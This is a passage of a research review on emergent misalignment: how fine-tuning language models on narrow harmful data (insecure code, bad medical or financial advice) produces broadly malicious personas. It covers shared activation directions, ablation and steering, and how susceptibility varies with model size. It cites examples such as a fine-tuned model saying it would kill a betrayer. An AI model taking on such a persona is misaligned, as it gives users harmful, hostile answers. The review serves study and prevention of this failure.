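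The subject and form of the text therefore both matter. Text about villains strengthens the villain feature, but the model's own character may not change without examples of the assistant behaving like a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. They couldn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effects of other properties of machine-written text, and testing answers written by people would help to separate them.

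### Comparing GPT-4o with the small models

Training on narrow harmful data has similar effects in GPT-4o and in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It strengthens features for jailbreak characters and sarcasm and weakens features for the assistant, and researchers can steer the resulting models back towards good behaviour. The toxic persona feature seems to have dominated more in GPT-4o than any single feature did in Llama and Qwen, where several had moderate effects.

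This difference could come from the autoencoders. The GPT-4o autoencoder had 16 times as many features as Arditi and Chen's and was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. It was also trained only on pretraining text, and when Arditi and Chen used only pretraining text for Llama, they found substantially fewer relevant features than with chat data.

The feature numbers have no meaning outside their own study. In GPT-4o, #10 is a position in a ranking, which could change with another set of fine-tuned models. In the open models, a number such as 87027 is an arbitrary position in one autoencoder's list. Vetter and colleagues found three of Arditi and Chen's ten Llama features again under the same numbers, but only because they used the same autoencoder. A new autoencoder trained on the same layer would number its features differently and might split one broad feature into several narrow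 ones.

Researchers can't compare directions from different models entry by entry either, so they have to compare the texts that activate two features and the behaviour each one causes, or test whether a direction from one model works in another after a suitable conversion.

The misalignment rates aren't directly comparable either. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and replaced absurd or satirical answers with new samples, while Vetter and colleagues used eight questions and filtered only for coherence. A sarcastic answer could therefore count as misaligned in Llama but not in GPT-4o. OpenAI has never disclosed how many parameters GPT-4o has, so even a fair comparison would not show how these features change with parameter count.

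## Whether separate fine-tunes and model families share one misaligned direction

The misaligned persona features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o resemble features in much smaller models, but features that look alike need not be the same direction. When researchers describe misaligned models as sharing a direction, they may mean any of four things, each of which requires different evidence:

- Separate fine-tunes of one model produce similar vectors. The cosine similarity between the vectors has to be higher than for unrelated fine-tunes of that model.
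- Separate fine-tunes change the weights in similar ways. Researchers have to compare the weights themselves, because different weight changes can move the activations in the same direction.
- One vector controls misalignment in several fine-tunes. A vector from one fine-tune has to raise or lower misalignment in another by more than a random vector of the same length does.
- One vector controls misalignment in several model families. Researchers have to convert the vector from one model's activation space to the other's, and the converted vector has to outperform random vectors there.

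### Fine-tunes of one model

Much of this research uses three datasets of harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, which Turner, Soligo and colleagues published in 2025. In another study that year, Soligo and colleagues extracted misaligned directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) adds that ablating a direction from one fine-tune reduced misalignment in others.

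Ablating a direction means removing an activation's projection on it:

h ← h − (h · v) × v

Here h is the activation and v is the unit vector. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto the toy malice direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation turns it into (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

Similarity between fine-tunes needs a baseline, because any two fine-tunes might shift a model's activations in partly the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the shifts in three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random weight changes. Fine-tuning on good advice would have been a better baseline, since Arditi and Chen found that it also strengthens many of the features associated with misalignment.

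Nadaf also looked for shared directions in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the answer's activations therefore had to come from the description. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference for each subject (code, medicine, finance and sports). The resulting subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

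Ablating the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while ablating a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Steering the original model along the persona subspace produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the model fine-tuned with the ablation also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. The ablation may have removed the model's ability to act as a reckless adviser at all, rather than only stopping bad advice from spreading to other subjects.

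Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied which attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) produce the misaligned direction in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of three fine-tunes, they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations towards that fine-tune's misaligned direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

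They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' output from one fine-tune to another, the copied output had 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The main weakness is that the test set has only nine questions. All the reference answers also came from the medical fine-tune, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

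Fine-tuning seems to leave the general layout of personality traits intact. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found this layout highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes, and used vectors from an instruct model to control misalignment in its fine-tunes. Ablating directions such as the "evil" vector raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it below 3%, the opposite of what the labels suggest. Perhaps these vectors represent a distinction between good and evil that the model relies on to avoid evil answers.

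### Similar weight changes

The fine-tunes of the 3B and 14B models used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction. For a weight matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 26.2 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying a 5,120 × r matrix by an r × 5,120 matrix, where r is the rank. Rank 1 requires 10,240 trainable numbers, and rank 32 requires about 328,000.

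In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues reported that the weight changes behind emergent misalignment share a subspace across training tasks. Nadaf tested whether such a subspace matters by building one from the weight changes of the three advice models, then preventing a new fine-tune from changing the weights within it. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking a random subspace did, but the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

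Researchers can't work out which weights to change just from knowing the shared direction in the activations. When Nadaf stopped training from changing the weights along the persona subspace found in the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Subtracting the persona component from the finished models' weight changes didn't selectively reduce misalignment either. That component made up only 0.3% of the total change.

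*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers a reason for the convergence. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe it, a broadly misaligned model has a lower loss on the training data, and is a more stable solution, than a model that misbehaves only on the training subject. Training on different narrow datasets would then tend to lead to the same general solution.

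### Moving and removing the direction in Qwen2.5

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt tested how the direction behaves in Qwen2.5 models, mainly at 32B. They counted misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones, so their rates are lower than in studies that exclude incoherent answers.

In one test, a misaligned direction was extracted from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added to another version that shared only its pretraining. Across three training runs, this produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth run gave too few misaligned answers to extract a direction. The effect is small but appears specific to misalignment, since a sentiment direction produced misaligned answers only 0.38% of the time. The effect also depends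 on the receiving model, because in a separate test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model gave misaligned answers but two instruction-tuned models did not.

Ablation had a larger effect. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing its own misaligned direction from the most effective layers cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%, and removing the misaligned direction of a model fine-tuned on insecure code did not lower it either. The medical model's misalignment therefore depends partly on a direction for which the insecure-code direction is not a substitute.

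Whether fine-tuning shifts activations towards the persona direction depends on the training method. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the instruct model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA at rank 32, but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of LoRA ranks, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The cosine similarity between the activation shift and the persona direction also fell as the rank increased, from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was −0.10, meaning the activations moved away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code produced a similar negative value, so this movement is a general effect of the method in this model.

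Drake and Eberstadt explain this by the training loss. At the start of training, moving the activations towards the persona lowers the loss on insecure code more than on secure code. A low-rank correction has limited capacity to learn the coding task separately, so using the existing persona is an easy way to fit the data. Full fine-tuning can learn the task directly, and afterwards moving the activations along the persona direction hardly changes the loss. On this account, training favours Soligo and colleagues' general solution only under some conditions.

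Full fine-tuning is not generally safe, since the same method produced 22% misaligned answers with bad medical advice. Nor does the explicitness of the harm in the data account for the difference:

| Data for full fine-tuning | Explicitness of harm (0–100) | Effect of the persona direction on the loss | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
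| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by the effect on the loss gives the right order, but a random ranking would do so one time in 24. GPT-4o is also an awkward case, because Wang and colleagues made it misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

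Surprisingly, steering Qwen2.5-7B away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. With random directions instead, misalignment was between 15.5% and 19.4%. Steering away from the persona is the reverse of preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector. Training seems to overcompensate for the subtraction.

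This is compatible with Nadaf's success in preventing misalignment by ablation. Suppose an activation has a projection of 2 on the persona direction. Subtracting 5 lowers it to −3, but training can restore it by changing the weights to add 5. Ablation sets the projection to 0 whatever the weights produce, so training can't restore it at that layer.

Ablation also reduced misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B model on insecure code with LoRA. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction. A simpler measure, describing the insecure code in the training prompts as a legitimate security exercise, reduced misalignment from 4.75% to zero. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, explicit requests for vulnerable code had similarly prevented misalignment in GPT-4o.

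### Differences between code and advice

The strongest evidence against a single direction comes from comparing more varied training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned 32B models on advice, insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content. For instance, the musical preference became the output of a short Python function. They averaged the cosine similarities between the resulting directions over all layers:

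| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
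| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

Directions from conversational datasets are very similar, even when one dataset is about medicine and the other about musical taste. Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowers the similarity considerably. Some of the similarity that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore come from the shared format of their datasets.

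Ablation gave a similar result. The OLMo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. One possible reason for the increase is that ablation removes negative projections as well as positive ones. In the toy example, the activation (−1, −3) has a projection of −3 on the malice direction, so ablation raises the projection to 0 and makes the activation more malicious. Without a random direction for comparison, it's hard to tell whether the increase is specific to the code direction.

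Drake and Eberstadt also found little overlap between directions, using a stricter measure. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the first number typically varies ten times as much as the second, dividing it by ten gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose similarity is 0. This rescaling, called whitening, reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.57 to 0.04.

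After whitening, the highest similarity between directions from different datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, and the other pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Noise can't explain such low values, because repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has a largely separate direction.

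These results limit the claim that fine-tunes share a direction but don't refute it. Nadaf's random weight changes acted on the same unevenly varying activations, yet they agreed with each other far less than the three advice models did. Haseeb and Tahir could exchange the output of attention heads between advice models with much of the effect intact. The evidence for sharing is fairly good among fine-tunes of one model on harmful advice, but weak between advice and insecure code. Ablating the code direction failed to realign a medical model in both studies that tried it.

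Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data led to more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. When they told the original models to be evil, there was no consistent relationship. This is good evidence against a complete change of character that applies equally everywhere, but it is compatible with a persona that becomes active mainly in situations resembling the training data.

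### Inconsistent self-assessment

Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets can describe themselves differently, which is some evidence against a single malicious persona. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned one.

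The second group still gave harmful answers. Over ten answers to each question, its security and legal models gave at least one harmful answer to 97% and 92% of questions, about as often as the models that described themselves as misaligned. The two groups also differed in which answers they recognised as their own. Shown one of its own very harmful answers and a harmless alternative, the financial model identified the harmful answer as its own 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, though less sharply.

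The format of the data can't fully explain this division, because legal and security advice ended up in the same group as code. A preliminary analysis of the activations suggests that the fine-tunes may share two directions, one for harmful behaviour and one for self-assessment, but combine them differently. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every fine-tuned model, so a model can move along one without moving along the other. Classifiers trained on one model's activations also worked well on the other fine-tunes.

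Combining several behaviours into one misalignment score can hide differences between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, using eight open models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often behaved quite differently. A vector that lowers the overall rate in two fine-tunes may therefore suppress different behaviours in each.

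### Unstable signals during training

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether misalignment has a stable internal signature. They alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad and good financial advice and tracked how the LoRA weights changed. Turner and colleagues had reported that the weights' path turned suddenly when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a turn around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour or recur in later phases.

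The team did not test for a shared direction, and this result provides little evidence about one, because two fine-tunes can take irregular paths and still end up with similar activations. The result is, however, evidence against using sudden turns in the weights as a warning sign.

Answer length confounded one of their results. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model and keep it aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the team matched the lengths, renewed training on bad advice made the model misaligned. If harmful answers are shorter than good ones in several datasets, the directions extracted from them could agree partly because they all represent brevity. Nadaf's comparison of identical answers avoids this problem for the subspace in the original model, but the agreement of 0.90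 between finished fine-tunes could still be partly due to length.

### Transfer between model families

Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, then tried to transfer directions between them. Each model came from a different family: Llama 3.2 (1B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B), Gemma 2 (2B) and Ministral 3 (3B). A model's direction was the average difference, over the same 115 prompts, between its activations before and after fine-tuning.

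Subtracting each model's own direction reduced the number of answers to 115 non-coding questions that contained code or references to insecure programming. The number fell from 83 to 32 in Llama and from 70 to 32 in Qwen. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while the result for Gemma was borderline.

Syed converted directions between models with a linear map fitted to predict one model's activations from another's on the same prompts. Six of the 12 possible transfers substantially reduced the number of answers with code. The converted Gemma direction lowered Qwen's count from 70 to 27, more than Qwen's own direction did. But random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well, so these results are not evidence of a shared misaligned direction. The converted vectors may have been so long that steering with almost any vector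 of that length would disrupt the fine-tuned behaviour.

The failure isn't strong evidence against a shared direction either. Gemma-2-2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so 115 prompts are far too few to determine an accurate map. The outcome was also stray code rather than harmful advice or hostility, and a direction for writing code in the wrong place may have little to do with a malicious persona.

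Transfer was asymmetric as well. Gemma's direction reduced stray code in all three other models, but none of their directions worked in Gemma. Similar asymmetries occur between fine-tunes of one model, so this result does not rule out a common direction. In Haseeb and Tahir's experiment, the financial model's heads fully replaced the medical model's, but the medical heads had only 59% of the effect in the financial model. The effect of a transfer depends on the strength of the intervention and on how easily the receiving model changes. Fine-tunes from different laboratories may also differ in training recipe and initial misalignment, so unequal transfer between them is hard to interpret.

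Researchers can compare models without converting directions from one to another by measuring how the directions within each model relate. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for seven traits. Within each model, the directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) tend to have positive cosine similarities with each other and negative ones with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern appears across architectures, most clearly in Gemma and least clearly in Qwen. Directions for good and bad traits may therefore relate in similar ways across families, but this doesn't establish that a misaligned direction from one family would control a model from another.

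### Transfer between model sizes

Studies have found misaligned directions with causal effects in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But each study extracted and tested its directions within a single model size, so the results show only that similar methods work at several sizes, not whether a direction from a small model would work in a larger one.

Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have 5,120 activations per token at each layer, but the models were trained separately, so the same coordinate may represent different things in each. A cosine similarity between their misaligned directions would therefore mean little. A proper test would use many ordinary prompts to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's, apply it to the first model's misaligned direction, and check whether the result is more similar to the second model's misaligned direction than mapped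 random directions are.

Even if such a direction transferred, fine-tuning might not use it the same way at both sizes. Drake and Eberstadt found that moving towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code at 32B but not at 7B. The 7B model still gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and they could extract a persona direction from those answers. A small model can therefore have a misaligned direction even if moving along it does little to lower the loss on insecure code.

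## How susceptibility to emergent misalignment varies with model size

Training on narrow harmful data can make both GPT-4o and models with only a few billion parameters broadly misaligned. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Of the two broadest comparisons, one found that misalignment increases with size across 13 models, while the other found no clear relationship across eight. The comparisons covered different ranges of sizes and used different training data, which explains much of the disagreement. Differences in how misalignment was measured may explain some of the rest.

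### The claim that larger models are more susceptible

Betley and colleagues argue in the supplement to their article that emergent misalignment is stronger in larger and more capable models. They chose the word "emergent" partly because researchers often use it for abilities that appear in larger language models but not in small ones.

After fine-tuning on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was also more misaligned than GPT-4.1-mini, while GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5 showed very little misalignment. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of these models. The mini versions are smaller than the full ones, but GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4o and may not be larger, so comparing those two gives better evidence about capability than about size.

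Misalignment also tended to increase with size in open models. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and Betley and colleagues report that misalignment increased with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. Two other 2025 studies, by Chua and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues, found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B.

Betley and colleagues explain the trend by the intent a model infers from its training data. They think that recognising the assistant in the data as malicious takes fairly advanced reasoning, and would be very surprised if a weak model did it.

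### Thirteen models trained on insecure code

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested the claim on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. For the open models, they did this twice with different random seeds.

Each copy then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and kill them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The measure of emergent misalignment is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, which removes any damage caused by fine-tuning on code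 in general.

The table gives the average difference over the two runs and the number of runs in which the insecure copy was significantly more misaligned. For mixture-of-experts models, the size is the total number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Average difference | Runs with significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.74 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671B | 1.82 | 1 of 2 |
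| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.12 | 2 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120B | 0.23 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base) | 70B | 1.53 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70B | −0.02 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 30B | 0.67 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 30B | 0.27 | 0 of 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | −0.97 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8B | 0.20 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8B | 0.07 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4B | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |

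Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. GPT-4o also showed a large difference, 2.38. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45% of the variance. The correlation was 0.76 when misalignment was measured by the share of badly misaligned completions instead of the average score. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of the models on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

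The correlation for insecure code depends on a few very large models, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone might produce it. Among the nine models with at most 120 billion parameters, the averages in the table have a rank correlation with size of only about 0.4, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's size of 200 billion parameters is also an outside estimate, and if that is far off, one of the points that most affect the correlation is in the wrong place.

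Using total parameters matters too. By active parameters, Qwen3-235B would rank below both 70B Llama models.

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how misaligned they become. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed twice as much misalignment as its base version. The 70B Llama base model became misaligned in one of two runs, while the post-trained 70B model did not. Comparisons within families give some support for a size trend, since the larger models were more misaligned among the post-trained Qwen3 models, the gpt-oss models and the base versions of Llama 3.1. The post-trained Llama models are an exception, with no significant misalignment at either 8B or 70B.

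### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested about eight checkpoints from each training run. In the seven runs that ended in significant misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that checkpoint after 8 of 40 training steps, Qwen3-235B after 12 steps in one run and 24 in the other, and the three affected base models after 28 to 36. The largest post-trained models were the first to become misaligned. Some of the unaffected models might also have become misaligned if training had continued.

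They conclude that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful. Their versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge in misalignment after about 40 steps, while those trained on insecure code were still improving at the coding task. The two studies used different numbers of examples per step, so their step counts aren't comparable. A checkpoint without a significant effect may also have an effect too small to detect with 720 completions.

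Stopping training early worked much less well for medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average 39% of the way through training, and no checkpoint kept at least 90% of the task performance without being misaligned. But some of the 240 sentence openings concern harm and human safety, so part of the measured misalignment may be the reckless advice itself rather than its spread to other subjects.

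### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size using their benchmark, EMERGE. It contains 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. For each fine-tuned model, they leave out items on the subject of its training data. They then compare how often the model misbehaves before and after fine-tuning:

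shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The division adjusts for how much the rate could have increased. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, the shift is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. A rise from 0% to 20% gives a shift of only 0.2.

The table lists the models by size, with the average shift over all behaviours and 13 harmful datasets. The last two columns give the percentage-point changes in scores on general capability tests and in the share of coherent answers.

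| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Change in capability | Change in coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |

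The rank correlation shows how closely the order by size matches the order by shift. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, we rank the eight models by each measure, take the difference between each model's two ranks, and square the differences. Here the squares add up to 94, so the correlation is

1 − (6 × 94) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = −0.12

Qwen3.8-27B may not belong in the comparison. Three quarters of its layers combine information across tokens using a mechanism other than attention, and the LoRA fine-tuning did not modify that mechanism. Its near-zero shift may therefore mean that the fine-tuning had little effect on the model. Without Qwen3.8-27B, the rank correlation is exactly 0.

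With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the data cannot rule out a moderate trend. Comparisons within families are more informative. The shift was slightly smaller in Qwen3 32B than in Qwen3 8B, and almost the same in Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so a difference as small as the one between the Qwen3 models might not appear again if the training were repeated.

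The Qwen3 result conflicts with earlier work on the same two sizes. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Chua and colleagues found that training on harmful medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9% of the time. Differences in the medical data, training settings or test questions could explain the conflict. Drake and Eberstadt's results in Qwen2.5 are closer to those in EMERGE. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 24% of answers were misaligned at 7B and 22% at 32B.

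EMERGE includes no models above 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion. For insecure code, the two studies largely agree in the range of model sizes they both cover. Averaged over the eight EMERGE models, fine-tuning on insecure code led to no misaligned answers on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, although it did increase discrimination on the broader test. EMERGE is therefore evidence against a steady increase in susceptibility between 4 and 70 billion parameters, but it does not show whether much larger models are more susceptible.

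A model's generation may matter more than its size within this range. The two most recent models in EMERGE, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the smallest shifts. But Betley and colleagues found the strongest effect in GPT-4.1, the newest model they tested, so newer models aren't more resistant in general.

### How the measurement changes the rate

The choice of questions alone can change the measured rate of misaligned answers severalfold. GPT-4o's 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On their 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment with the same eight questions, only 7.5% of answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure instead of secure code lowered the average alignment score by 32 points on a 100-point scale for a question about the model's wish,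 but by only 2 points for the question from a user who is fed up with her husband.

Scoring the same answers differently also changes the measured misalignment rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judges and thresholds and obtained rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also varied whether an answer scoring exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned. In a check by Li and colleagues, human and automatic scores for how evil answers were agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.60.

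Differences of this kind between studies are as large as many of the reported differences between model sizes. They matter less within one study, provided the judge scores small and large models by the same standard. This may not hold if small models write more clumsily and the judge wrongly scores clumsy answers as malicious.

The format of the training data and the questions also has a large effect. Converting advice into code, or insecure code into advice, reduced misalignment in every case that Li and colleagues tested, by 52.5% on average. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, misalignment appeared even in some insecure-code models that had shown none before. A small model that appears unaffected by training on insecure code may therefore be misaligned mainly when it writes code.

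Incoherent answers can distort the misalignment rate in either direction. Nadaf notes that a judge may not rate meaningless text as harmless, so counting every answer with a low alignment score can make a model look more misaligned only because it writes worse. Excluding incoherent answers avoids this, but then the rate depends on whether the denominator is all answers or only the coherent ones.

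Whether a larger model appears more misaligned than a smaller one can depend on whether the misalignment rate is a share of all answers or only of coherent ones. Suppose a small and a large model each give 100 answers. The small model gives 50 coherent answers, 10 of them misaligned, and the large one gives 95 coherent answers, 14 of them misaligned. The small model has the higher rate among coherent answers (20% compared with about 15%) but the lower rate among all answers (10% compared with 14%).

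Excluding incoherent answers is likely to distort comparisons between smaller and larger models. In EMERGE, the share of coherent answers fell by at least 14 percentage points in all four models with up to 14 billion parameters, and by at most 13 points in the four larger ones. The smaller models' misalignment rates are therefore based on a more heavily filtered set of answers. If the most misaligned answers also tend to be incoherent, this filtering would make the smaller models look less misaligned than they are.

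A model can also give harmful answers because it has become less competent. Ministral 3 14B had the largest shift in EMERGE, but it also lost the most capability, so some of the shift may be due to errors. Domingues and colleagues point out that lost capability can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much and had only a moderate shift.

Even harmless fine-tuning can produce answers that judges consider misaligned. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. The figure was 4.5% with harmless data about excrement. If a small model gives 5% misaligned answers after training on harmful data, researchers therefore need a comparison like Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code models before they can attribute that rate to the harm in the data.

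The apparent size threshold also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Training on insecure code reduced truthfulness in 13 of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, but caused significant misalignment on the sentence completions in only seven. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B became less truthful in both of its runs, so the training did affect it.

### Misalignment without harmful fine-tuning

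Two related effects also tend to be stronger in larger models. The first is misalignment caused by harmful examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave models 16 examples of bad advice or common misconceptions, followed by an unrelated question. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time after bad advice and 24% after misconceptions.

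In nine comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the larger model was more misaligned in five, the smaller one in one, and three were too close to call. But five of the comparisons use Gemini or Grok models, whose sizes Google and xAI have not disclosed. The other four compare Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, with two versions of the 80B Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Max was more misaligned in three of these, but its misalignment rate was only about 1%. In the fourth, the smaller model, which reasons before answering, had the higher rate, at 3.4% compared with 1.3%.

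The automatic judge may also have understated the misalignment rates. Two of the researchers checked 136 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. One considered 26 of them misaligned and the other 27, while the judge flagged 17.

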